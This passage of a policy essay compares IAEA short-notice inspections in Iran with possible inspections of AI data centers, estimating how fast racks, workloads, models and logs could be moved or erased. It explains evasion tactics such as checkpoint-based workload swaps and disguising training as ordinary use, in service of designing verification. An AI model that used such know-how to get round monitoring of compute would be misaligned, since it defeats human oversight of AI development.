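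The bigger problem with the model is that a secret workshop is not among the 1,300 places, so a random draw would never select it. Inspectors go there only if something points to it, such as a satellite image, an export record, a defector or a tip from another government. Once they have a good lead, a visit may be almost certain, provided the state lets them in. So a government planning secret work away from its declared sites should worry much more about leaks than about the number of visits each year.

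Choosing visits deliberately makes sense because a random draw would send most inspectors to places that nobody suspects. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) addresses the same problem for routine inspections, and how to divide them rationally among states. But deliberate choices are easier to predict than random ones. If a government knows what the IAEA is interested in, it can put its secret work somewhere else.

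### What inspection games add

A real violator would watch the inspectors and time its violation, whereas the one in the model so far only waits to see whether anybody comes. Mathematicians study this as an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes such a game as a contest between an inspector and an inspectee who may want to break an agreement and would plan the breach strategically. The ideal inspection scheme makes compliance the inspectee's best choice.

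According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation if the state expects to gain less from it than from complying. Suppose the state gains *d* if it gets away with the violation, loses *b* if inspectors catch it in time, and gets zero if it complies. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, the violation is worth (1 − *p*)*d* − *pb* on average. This is negative, so inspections deter the violation, when *p* is greater than *d*/(*d* + *b*).

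If the penalty is as large as the gain, the chance of detection therefore has to be above 50% to deter concealment. If the chance is 11%, the penalty must be about eight times the gain. For the centrifuge parts in the table, the penalty would have to be 18 times the gain with a day's notice, and between four and five times with two hours' notice. Shorter notice can therefore make up for a weaker penalty in a building full of portable equipment.

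Timing also matters. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) consider a plant that inspectors visit once during the year and again at the end, when they are certain to discover any violation. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes on.

If the operator can wait for the visit and start afterwards, the best time for inspectors to come is midyear. A violation then lasts six months whether the operator starts in January or just after the visit. To deter it, the penalty must be at least half of what the operator would gain from a full year of undetected cheating. If the operator has to fix a starting date without knowing when the visit will come, the threshold falls to 1/*e*, or about 37%. Surprise therefore reduces the necessary penalty by about a quarter, which is useful but less than the attention given to unannounced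 inspections might suggest.

Deterrence also depends on whether the operator can tell that the visits are over. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares a fixed number of inspections, known to the operator, with a scheme that fixes only the average number. It finds that the fixed number has no deterrent effect, since an operator who has counted the last visit can cheat safely. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) covers a similar game in which the inspectee counts the visits. In one version, the inspector openly commits to a random schedule, and the inspectee complies as long as visits remain. The Additional Protocol sets no quota of visits, which helps the IAEA here because an inspector can ask to see the same building again a few days later.

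Frequent visits can also substitute for thorough ones. Avenhaus and Krieger find that, in a store with 100 sealed casks of spent fuel, a violation would last equally long on average whether inspectors check 78 seals in one visit or 39 in each of two visits.

These results depend on how much a state would gain from cheating and lose from getting caught, and Avenhaus and Krieger point out that practitioners have never estimated either. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, instead use a rule of thumb that each spent-fuel store in the EU should have at least a 20% chance of an unannounced inspection every year. For Germany's 16 stores, that means four inspections a year in total. Avenhaus and Krieger found no justification for the 20%, but it is nearly twice the 11% in the simple model. The stores are also places the IAEA already knows about.

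A full analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. Inspectors can distribute four visits among those 16 German stores, with three possible dates at each, in 193,860 ways. Researchers have made more progress on narrower problems. For example, *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) combines an inspection game with a simulated centrifuge plant to find the best use of a limited budget. Such models are better at comparing inspection schemes than at predicting whether a particular government will cheat.

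### Three attempts to remove the evidence

Iran had months or years to clean up Kalaye Electric, Turquzabad and Lavisan-Shian, so none of them is a fair test of a 24-hour rule. But they give some idea of how long nuclear evidence lasts when a government tries to remove it.

#### Kalaye Electric

The Kalaye Electric Company had a workshop in Tehran where Iran made and tested centrifuges. The IAEA learned of it from open sources and asked to visit in February 2003. Iran had not yet signed an Additional Protocol. Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, gives the sequence of events from the standpoint of a former head of the agency's safeguards department:

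- In February Iran declined the request.
- In March it let inspectors see part of the premises but kept one building closed, saying that it was a store and that no keys were available.
- In May it let them see everything but not take samples.
- In August, almost six months after the first request, it let them take samples.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records "considerable modification of the premises" between March and August. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory. The agency warned that the building work might affect the samples.

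The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, which did not match anything Iran had declared. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report under the same title, the agency discussed the results with Iran on 16 September. Five weeks later, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. It had previously claimed that the 1.9 kilograms of gas used in the tests had leaked through valves.

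The renovation clearly failed to remove the particles, but they were probably not the only reason for the admission. In June, the IAEA's centrifuge experts had already concluded that Iran could not have reached the technical level of its Natanz plant through open sources and computer simulation alone, without testing machines on uranium gas, and the samples were also evidence of such testing.

Hirsch notes that if an Additional Protocol had been in force, Iran would have had to declare the workshop, and the IAEA could have visited on 24 hours' notice to resolve its questions. Inspectors might then have arrived before the building work began.

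#### Turquzabad

The IAEA assessed that Iran stored containers of nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both at Turquzabad. Some of these containers had come from the pilot plant at Varamin. A Jerusalem Post article on research by the nuclear analyst David Albright reports that Varamin's operators had labeled five containers "essential" and eight "nonessential." One of the essential containers held small uranium gas cylinders and was in the highest class of contamination.

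From early November 2018, the IAEA could see in commercial satellite images that somebody was scraping and landscaping the ground at Turquzabad. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found several types of man-made uranium particles, including low-enriched uranium and slightly depleted uranium. The work at Varamin could not explain all of them.

However, the containers were gone. The IAEA believes Iran dismantled some on site and moved others intact in 2018 to a location the agency does not know. Iran says it dismantled all of them at Turquzabad, and it denies any nuclear activity or storage there.

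Scraping the site at Turquzabad failed to hide that uranium had been there, but moving the containers did hide where the uranium went. A government that wants to keep its material may find this result acceptable. In his June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said that Iran had "sought to sanitize the locations" and that the agency could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards.

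#### Lavisan-Shian

Iran went further at Lavisan-Shian, where it cleared and levelled the location in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA believes that people there had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal to produce flakes and chemically processed the flakes at least twice. Inspectors had access to the location in 2004, but in 2021 the agency decided that another visit would have "no verification value".

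In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that it no longer regarded the matter as outstanding, although it had not received a good explanation. It thought further efforts were unlikely to succeed because Iran was providing too little information, the location had been levelled and too much time had passed. The agency still believed that Iran had used undeclared uranium there.

Destroying the evidence at Lavisan-Shian worked, at least in part. Iran avoided a sampling visit, and the IAEA gave up on the open question. But levelling a location takes heavy machinery and a good deal of time, and the result is visible in satellite images. The clearance also did not stop the IAEA from later linking Lavisan-Shian to the other three locations and to the nuclear material missing in Iran, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, reports.

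#### How long the traces last

Particles remained at Turquzabad after about three months of scraping and landscaping, at Kalaye after the renovation, and at Varamin 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings. The IAEA thought sampling pointless at only one of the four sites, which Iran had thoroughly cleared and levelled.

A few days' difference in notice will therefore probably not decide whether inspectors find traces of uranium in a building that has held it. Equipment, however, can be removed before they arrive. At Lashkar Ab'ad, west of Tehran, Iran had a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers. The IAEA first mentioned the location to Iran in May 2003 and gained access that August. Goldschmidt writes that Iran had dismantled the equipment in May and taken it to Karaj, together with uranium metal.

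### Work that leaves no particles

Much of the work on a nuclear weapon does not involve uranium or plutonium. Engineers can calculate how a warhead would behave, draw its parts, machine them from ordinary metals and test conventional explosives. Inspectors would find no uranium on a centrifuge rotor that has never held uranium gas. Goldschmidt makes the same point about weapons research at universities and military workshops, and says the protocol does not give inspectors prompt access to such places.

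The evidence of this kind of work is in objects, files and people's memories. Staff can remove a rack of rotor tubes overnight, and they could carry out a hard drive in a coat pocket even if inspectors gave only two hours' notice. The people who did the work are harder to remove, but the protocol does not mention a right to interview them.

In 2005 Iran did not let the IAEA speak to two officials who had bought equipment for a research centre at Lavisan-Shian, and by May 2008 the agency had still not been able to interview one of them. Goldschmidt considers interviews nearly worthless if they take place months late, in a government office, with officials listening. Documents can also take years to obtain. Iran showed inspectors a one-page handwritten offer of centrifuge technology in January 2005 but did not give them a copy until October 2007.

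This gap is serious, but anyone who wants a bomb must eventually handle nuclear material, and sampling might then detect it. The experts' conclusion about Natanz suggests that a state can design centrifuges on a computer but cannot get them to work well without uranium gas. Short notice and sampling together may therefore do little against early research but more against later steps.

### Whether inspectors recognise what they find

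Inspectors can tell from uranium particles that uranium was present, and often how enriched it was, but not always who brought it or when. Iran attributed the enriched particles at Kalaye to centrifuge parts that were already contaminated when it bought them abroad.

Such explanations can be true. In 2003 the IAEA found undeclared depleted uranium at a Tehran research reactor and a nearby laboratory. Iran suggested that some of it might have come from imported shielded containers. The agency compared the particles with samples from the countries that had supplied the containers and accepted that this was possible. Other explanations are much harder to check. In its reply to the IAEA's 2025 assessment, Iran blamed "sabotage and/or malicious act" for the contamination at the disputed locations.

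Recognition is harder still at undeclared places, where inspectors may have to wait months for sample results before they are allowed to look around. According to Goldschmidt, this is why the IAEA agreed to a voluntary "visit" to the Parchin military site in Iran, where inspectors could at least look around, instead of asking for complementary access. But Iran let them choose only one of the four areas of interest they had identified, and they picked five buildings there.

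Recognizing non-nuclear equipment depends largely on the inspector's expertise. The IAEA's specialists could tell that the machines at Natanz were an early European design, while a less experienced inspector might have seen only rows of metal cylinders. When Iran later rejected several experienced inspectors, it probably reduced the chance that an inspector would notice something odd, even though it did not change the notice periods.

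### What discovery costs

The IAEA cannot punish a state. Its Board can report the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. Hirsch wrote in 2004 that the Board had been reluctant to report Iran at all.

Iran's case moved slowly. The agency discussed the Kalaye particles with Iran in September 2003. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council's first resolution, in July 2006, imposed no sanctions. The first sanctions came that December, more than three years after the agency took the samples. Avenhaus and Krieger cite an IAEA estimate that a state that already had highly enriched uranium or plutonium would need only 7 to 10 days to turn it into parts for a weapon. They preferred to model detection "as soon as possible" rather than within a fixed critical time,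 partly because the world takes weeks or months to react.

Libya was treated even more leniently. After it gave up its weapons programmes, the Board reported it to the Security Council for information only and praised its cooperation, and the Council imposed no sanctions. This leniency was sensible because it gives other governments a reason to confess, but a government might also conclude that it can risk concealment and confess later.

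Goldschmidt proposes making the consequences of non-compliance more predictable through a standing Security Council resolution. Any state that the IAEA reported for non-compliance would automatically have to give wider access, including to people and documents, within 24 hours. If it refused, it would have to suspend enrichment and similar work, and if it still refused, other states would stop military cooperation with it. The Council has not adopted such a resolution. It would probably deter concealment more than cutting the notice period from 24 hours to 12, but it would need the consent of the Council's five permanent members, whose disagreements make the consequences unpredictable now.

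Besides any Security Council action, discovery may lead other countries to cut off trade or attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, though Iran's large declared stock of highly enriched uranium was surely a more pressing worry than old particles at Varamin. A state that keeps inspectors out also loses the benefit of a favorable IAEA report. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material.

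Deterrence depends on how much worse off a government expects to be if it is caught than if it complies. If it expects sanctions or an attack whatever it does, the threat of discovery deters it much less.

### Moving the work away from declared sites

A visit can discourage a government from cheating at one place without discouraging it from cheating elsewhere. The clearest example is the two-hour rule, which Hirsch traces to Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha. A government in Iraq's position today would be foolish to hide such work in the buildings next to an inspected reactor, but it could rent a warehouse across town, where the rule does not apply.

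Moving secret work away from a declared nuclear site gives intelligence services more chances to detect it. A declared site already has guards, laboratories, ventilation, trained staff and an innocent reason for lorries to arrive with uranium. Elsewhere, the government has to provide all this again in secret. More people know about the work, more equipment changes hands, and scientists disappear from their usual jobs. Short notice at declared sites can therefore help expose a programme in a place where inspectors have no right to short notice.

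Iran's history fits this pattern loosely. Between 1981 and 1993 it carried out undeclared uranium experiments at its nuclear research centres in Tehran and Esfahan, and it secretly separated a little plutonium in Tehran. Its centrifuge work took place mainly at its atomic energy organisation's premises until 1997, when the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, and then moved to Kalaye Electric. The protocol may not have caused the move, since Iran had not accepted it and may simply have needed a better workshop. Iran also had another reason to leave, because the IAEA could take environmental samples at declared sites from 1995.

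### What could show that deterrence works

Deterrence is hard to measure because a violation that a government decided against leaves no trace. If inspectors visit a hundred buildings and find nothing, the government may never have wanted to cheat, may have been put off by the prospect of a visit, or may have hidden everything in time. In October 2003, for example, inspectors followed up press reports about an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran. They visited three locations and saw no enrichment work, but that result doesn't show whether there had ever been anything to deter.

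Comparing states with and without a protocol also reveals little about deterrence. A government with nothing to hide has little reason to reject one, so states with a protocol would probably commit fewer violations even if it deterred nobody.

The best evidence of deterrence would come from inside a government, such as minutes of a meeting at which officials abandoned or moved a project because inspectors might come. Researchers could also ask former members of weapons programmes, although these people might exaggerate the role of inspections to make their decisions look more principled. Failing that, it might be informative if several states moved secret work off their nuclear sites soon after accepting the protocol.

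Clean-ups are easier to observe than deterrence. Iran's scraping of the ground at Turquzabad suggests that it took the chance of a visit seriously. But the scraping only shows that Iran wanted to hide old work, and Iran had still kept the containers there for about nine years.

The parts of the model that do not depend on anybody's motives would be much easier to test. The IAEA could ask a cooperative state to set up mock centrifuge workshops, give one team two hours to clear them and another team 24, and then send in inspectors who did not know how much time each team had. That would replace some of the invented numbers in the table with measured ones. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, argues more generally that extra money and better technology will not help unless the agency develops standards for judging how strong its safeguards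 are.

### How much of the work short notice does

The case for short notice is reasonable even without direct evidence that it deters concealment. It places very little burden on the IAEA, and it protects evidence that sampling can't replace, such as equipment, drawings and stocks of parts. It also constrains a violator every day, whether or not inspectors come. A team that may have to empty a building in two hours can't bolt down large machines or let parts pile up, and it needs lorries and a hiding place ready at all times. With a week's notice, the team could work normally and clean up after the notice arrived.

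The Iranian cases suggest that sampling and intelligence do more than short notice to expose concealment. Inspectors went to Kalaye and Lashkar Ab'ad because of outside information, and open-source reports also preceded Iran's disclosure of Natanz. Particles survived delays far longer than any notice period proposed in the negotiations. The samples from Varamin and Turquzabad would almost certainly have looked the same if Iran had been entitled to 72 hours' notice instead of 24.

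At places that have held uranium, most of the deterrence seems to come from sampling, and the exact notice period matters little. At centrifuge workshops and side buildings on nuclear sites, short notice probably matters a good deal, though nobody has shown how much.

Away from declared sites, short notice is useful only once the IAEA knows where to go. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016, and the containers stayed at Turquzabad until 2018. For about two years, the IAEA could have requested access to the location on a day's notice if it had known about them. Iran might have moved some of them overnight, but the agency would already have been watching the place.

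## How quickly evidence in an AI data center can change

In nuclear inspections, the difference between two hours' notice and 24 matters mostly for things a crew can carry away, because uranium traces remain after either. An AI data center has no equivalent of those traces. Apart from the building and its power supply, people can move, rewire or delete nearly everything an inspector might want to see. Some of these changes would take weeks and others minutes, so the right notice period depends on what the inspectors are checking.

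If states agreed to declare their AI chips and keep model training below a limit, inspectors would need to count the chips and check the workload, meaning the computation the chips are running.

### From buildings to log files

| Evidence | Time needed to change it | After 24 hours' notice | After two hours' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power supply and cooling | Months | Unchanged | Unchanged |
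| Installed chips at a large site | Days to weeks | Mostly still there | Nearly all still there |
| Cabling and network configuration | Hours to days | Possibly changed | Possibly changed in places |
| Running workloads, stored models and logs | Minutes to hours | Whatever the operator wants to show | The same |

Buildings are the slowest to change. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Dismantling one would be quicker but would still take months.

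It is harder to say how quickly cabling can change. NVIDIA's (2025) user guide for its GB200 rack, which holds 72 AI chips, describes fixed copper connections inside the rack and a separate network between racks, with about one port per chip. Rewiring a site with half a million chips by hand would take a long time. But administrators can also use software settings to change which machines communicate, and an inspector who looks only at the cables would miss that.

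A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. The smallest data drive that the manufacturer HPE lists for its newer GB300 rack holds 3.84 terabytes, so the model would fit on one drive. A single 400-gigabit network port running at full speed could copy the model to another machine in 40 seconds.

### A site the size of Colossus 2

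Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, an AI data center in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts of IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. Only a site at New Carlisle ranks higher, with 1,037 megawatts.

HPE gives a nominal power of 132 kilowatts and a weight of 3,300 pounds, or 1.5 tonnes, for a GB300 rack with 72 chips. If all 946 megawatts went into such racks, the site would hold:

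946,000 kW ÷ 132 kW ≈ 7,200 racks

These racks would contain about 516,000 chips and weigh about 10,700 tonnes. The true number of racks is probably somewhat lower, because switches and storage also use power. Lenovo lists 135 kilowatts for a similar rack, which would barely change the estimate. A company filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* is also consistent with it, listing 220,000 additional GB300 processors and over 400 additional megawatts, or at least 131 kilowatts for every 72 chips. The 946-megawatt figure is more uncertain. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 5,100 to 10,000 racks.

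One well-known case shows how quickly racks can be removed from a data center. In December 2022, Elon Musk wanted to empty a data center in Sacramento that Twitter was renting. According to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023), a manager told him the move would take at least six to nine months. Musk, some relatives and a crew from his other companies then moved over 700 racks in three days, or about 233 a day, using every lorry they could find in the city. The whole move involved 5,200 racks, according to Data Center Dynamics' *X/Twitter claims $100m in annual savings after exiting Sacramento data center*.

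The Sacramento racks weighed about 2,500 pounds each. A GB300 rack is a third heavier and is liquid-cooled, so an improvised crew may not be able to move 233 a day. A government that had planned for an inspection could move more. The second row of this table assumes ten loading bays in use around the clock, 12 racks to a lorry, two hours to load each lorry, and enough staff to disconnect the racks in time.

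| Assumed rate | Racks gone after 2 hours | Racks gone after 24 hours | Share of the site gone after 24 hours | Time to empty the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Sacramento | 19 | 233 | 3% | 31 days |
| Prepared crew | 120 | 1,440 | 20% | 5 days |

Even the prepared crew would leave four fifths of the site behind after a day. But 1,440 racks hold more than 100,000 chips, and the 233 racks in the first row hold almost 17,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, defines large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A state could therefore remove a small percentage of a site like this and still have enough chips for a serious violation. Inspectors couldn't detect the removal just by glancing down the aisles.

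If inspectors already had a list of what should be in each position, checking a random sample would probably be enough to detect a large removal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose such a list, with inspectors checking that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If 1,440 racks were missing, checking 20 random positions would have a 99% chance of detecting the removal. If 233 were missing, checking 100 positions would have a 96% chance. If only 14 racks were missing, holding about 1,000 chips, checking 100 positions would have an 18% chance, so inspectors would usually miss a removal that small.

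Inspectors would also have to check the trays inside the racks, because a full rack and a half-empty one can look alike from the aisle. Spare parts need to be on the list too. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to 2% of the order. At this site, that would be about 2,600 trays with more than 10,000 chips, legitimately stored outside the racks.

To run 1,440 racks elsewhere, a state would also need another 190 megawatts and the cooling to match, which is hard to hide. It could store the racks in a warehouse and wait, but it could not use them for training in the meantime.

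Notice of 24 hours may well be enough for counting chips at a large site, but only if the state lets inspectors in when the notice expires. Iran kept IAEA inspectors waiting for more than 200 days at Varamin, and even the Sacramento crew could have emptied a data center the size of Colossus 2 in 31 days.

### A cluster of about 1,000 chips

The result is very different for a small cluster that a state has not declared. For example, a cluster of 128 servers with eight AI chips each would have 1,024 chips. NVIDIA lists one such server, the DGX B300, at 14.5 kilowatts and 168 kilograms. The whole cluster would draw 1.9 megawatts and weigh 21.5 tonnes, about as much as 14 of the big racks, and it would fit into two lorries.

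If four crews each disconnected and loaded one server every half hour, they would remove 16 servers from a 128-server cluster in two hours and all of them in 16 hours. Working twice as fast, they would finish in eight hours, but three quarters of the servers would still be there after two. Inspectors who gave two hours' notice would therefore find most of the cluster, while those who gave a day's notice would find an empty room with an unusually large power supply, which the owner could explain in several ways.

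Short notice would leave less time to remove chips from an undeclared building, as it does for rotor tubes in a centrifuge workshop. But under rules like those of the Additional Protocol, inspectors would have to give 24 hours' notice if that building were outside a site. The shorter notice period would apply at the large declared site, where inspectors don't need it to count chips.

A single cluster of 1,000 chips is below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. But Scher and Thiergart expect that states will increasingly be able to spread one training run across many locations, and they give groups of 5,000 chips as an example. They doubt that an agreement could safely ignore data centers with hundreds or a few thousand AI chips.

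### Why two hours is too long for a workload check

Suppose inspectors at the large site want to know whether the operator is training a forbidden model. If they give notice at 10:00 and enter at 12:00, they see only the workload running at 12:00.

AI companies have good reason to make training easy to interrupt, because some hardware is always failing in a cluster of half a million chips. According to the company's guide, NVIDIA's management software saves a running job's state, called a checkpoint, so that the job can resume after a fault with little lost work. An operator can therefore stop one job and start another well within two hours. Interrupting a 90-day training run for a ten-hour visit would lengthen the run by less than half a percent.

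Shortening the notice to 15 minutes would help only a little, because inspectors need longer than that to get through the gate and find the right hall. An operator can change the workload in that time.

Stored models and logs have the same weakness if only the operator controls them. A missing log would not prove much, since companies routinely delete old logs to save space. An agreement could require the operator to preserve everything from the moment of the request, but inspectors would still need a way to tell whether anything was missing.

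For a workload check, the length of the notice matters much less than whether someone was already recording when it arrived. The operator must also be unable to edit the record afterwards without detection.

### Records that exist before the notice

Researchers have proposed many ways to make such records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative, and Baker and colleagues assess six groups of methods. They broadly agree that the records that would reveal most about a workload are the furthest from ready.

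| Record | What a later visitor could learn from it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and monitored exits | Whether racks, trays or cables have moved since the last visit | Basic equipment exists; cameras built to the IAEA's standard are not on sale |
| Seals | Whether somebody has opened a cabinet | Simple seals exist; tamper-evident hardware for chips needs development |
| Power meters | Roughly how much computing took place, and when | Usable for rough totals |
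| Network taps | Which chips worked together, and whether their traffic fits the declared workload | Designs, with research problems still open |
| Chip-based logs | How many operations a chip performed, or which model it helped to train | Years of development |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Which customer used which chips, and for how long | In daily use |

#### Cameras and seals

Cameras would let inspectors who come in June check what has happened to the hardware since March. Data centers already have many cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors would want to install their own. They also suggest joint monitoring of the exits, which has a precedent in START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Together, these measures could catch the removal of 14 racks that a random sample would probably miss.

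The equipment is not quite ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the IAEA's tamper-proof cameras as the ideal option but notes that they are not commercially available. It suggests an ordinary commercial camera with a security chip and digital certificates, though it could not confirm that the camera records the time and place in its images. Both matter, because a picture of a full hall is of little use as evidence if nobody can tell when it was taken.

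A broken seal shows that somebody opened a cabinet, but not what they did inside. Seals work well on a cask of spent fuel that nobody needs to touch for years. In a data center, technicians frequently open racks to replace failed parts, so inspectors would find many broken seals and need a repair record for each.

#### Power meters

Electricity use is the easiest trace of computation to record. If an operator says that a hall stood idle in May but the meter shows 100 megawatts, the operator must explain the discrepancy. Ansari considers power monitoring ready to deploy for coarse checks like this. But a meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

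Combining power with other measurements gives better results. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data such as power, network traffic and how busy the chips were, but the operators were not trying to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart think a state could make training look like ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower, a delay that a government with billions to spend could easily accept.

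One proposed way to make this harder is for an inspector to read the code of a permitted workload once while recording its power use and network traffic. On later visits, inspectors would compare the meter records with that baseline and ask to see the code again only if they no longer matched. Showing code from time to time is a lot to ask of an operator, but much less than giving permanent access.

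#### Network taps

When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data. Chips that answer users' questions work in much smaller groups, and each group needs to exchange little more than text with the outside. A device on the network cables could therefore record evidence of what the chips were doing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway that captures and processes a cluster's traffic so that both sides can verify it later. Baker and colleagues list the remaining work, including building suitable taps and finding a way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload. They expect that states could get around network taps, power sensors and chip-based logs until there is substantial progress on such problems.

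A cruder option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could run a model that answers questions but could not usefully take part in a large training run. Workloads change in minutes, so inspectors would check the network equipment instead, which takes longer to change and which cameras can watch. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this option feasible within a year.

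Ansari is more sceptical and reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the largest ones, so the limits would probably still hamper a state today, though it is unclear for how long.

#### Chip-based logs

The most informative record would come from the chips. In one proposal Ansari describes, a chip's built-in software would regularly save a snapshot of the model being trained and compute a short code from it. The chip could send the code to a server the inspectors trust. Months later, inspectors would pick some chips, compare their codes with the operator's declared training history, and have part of the training repeated on a computer both sides trust. An operator could still delete the model, but it could not easily invent a different history, because a different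 model would give different codes.

None of this is ready for use between rival states. NVIDIA's H100, an older AI chip, already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari quotes an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If the work began in January 2027, such chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. AI help with engineering may shorten development, but somebody would still have to manufacture the new chips and replace the old ones.

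Scher and Thiergart hoped it would be faster to put a separate secure processor and the AI chip in one tamper-proof box. In 2024 they thought one version could take less than two years to design and test. In April 2026 Ansari still listed such designs among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

#### How much of the computing the records must cover

The operator would use these records for what researchers call compute accounting, in which it shows what its chips did most of the time and argues that too little time is left over for a violation. At a very large site, the records must be very precise. In a 30-day month, 516,000 chips provide about 370 million chip-hours. If the records explain 99% of them, the remaining 1% equals more than 5,000 chips running continuously all month.

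Honest operators' declarations would have gaps too. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and a declaration may not count the repeats. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed one and a half times as many, so a third of the work is missing from the declaration.

#### What works in the meantime

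Until better devices exist, inspectors would depend on simpler sources. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, hardware and network use to bill their customers, and Ansari considers these data usable now. These records do not cover companies or governments that run their own machines, and inspectors would probably worry about those operators most.

People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready, since they need no new technology. An engineer who spent three months on a secret training run will remember it long after the logs are gone. Leaving out a right to interviews, as the Additional Protocol does, would weaken an AI agreement more than it weakens the Protocol, because AI inspectors would not have the dust samples that IAEA inspectors can rely on. But these methods work only if someone is willing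 to talk or lies unconvincingly.

Inspectors could also read the code. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often replace immature technology. But a state would then have to show a rival some of its most valuable secrets.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Computation leaves no residue like the uranium particles at Varamin. A chip that spent six months training a forbidden model looks the same as one that spent six months answering users' questions, and its working memory is erased when the power is turned off. If nobody kept records, inspectors who arrive late at a data center may find no evidence of what its chips were used for.

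Evidence in a data center is also much easier to hide. When Iran moved its containers away from Turquzabad, it had to find another place for them and risk someone noticing the lorries. A state that deletes a model from one data center loses nothing if it has a copy elsewhere. The threat of a visit therefore puts less pressure on it, since it can delete the evidence within minutes and carry on afterwards.

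### Where data centers are easier

Big data centers, however, are very hard to hide and much more conspicuous than centrifuge plants. Colossus 2 can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. According to TechSpot, AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment extends outside the buildings, where satellites can see it. Epoch AI compared its estimate for Colossus 2 with the visible cooling equipment, which could support about 850 megawatts of computing, and with the power generation, which could support about 900. An outsider can therefore estimate the site's size without asking for access.

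Chips are also easier to account for than uranium powder, which nobody can measure exactly. They can be counted one by one and can carry serial numbers, so if even one is missing, the records won't match the inventory. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so it would be fairly easy to register new ones there. The millions already in use would be much harder to trace.

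Power draw shows the size of a site but not what its chips are doing, and it is much less useful for smaller sites. Epoch AI mostly tracks data centers of 100 megawatts or more and says smaller ones are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think searches might find secret data centers with more than 50,000 chips, which in GB300 racks would draw about 92 megawatts. The cluster of 1,024 chips would draw about a fiftieth of that. States might also hide clusters in less obvious places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, noise or images would reveal a cluster there.

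For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. If 128 servers disappeared from a register, inspectors would know they were missing, but not where to look for them.

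## What terms an AI data-center access right would need

No treaty gives international inspectors the right to enter an AI data center. In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals for controlling AI computing as conceptual or in early negotiation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes evaluators inside AI labs, but under national law. They might catch a company that skips precautions, but they would do little to reassure a rival government, which would also want to know whether the state itself was running a secret project.

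### What the published proposals contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text on treaty access, in the form of a draft agreement. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. It would put the United States and China in charge and forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single rack of 72 newer chips exceeds that limit.

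*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a slower route, in which an International AI Agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes and try out inspections only in its fifth and last phase. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares inspections to tax audits, which happen after the event. Such inspections work only if records have been kept, and a data center's operator can delete its own records.

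| Proposal | Who may demand access | Where | Grounds | Notice | If the state refuses |
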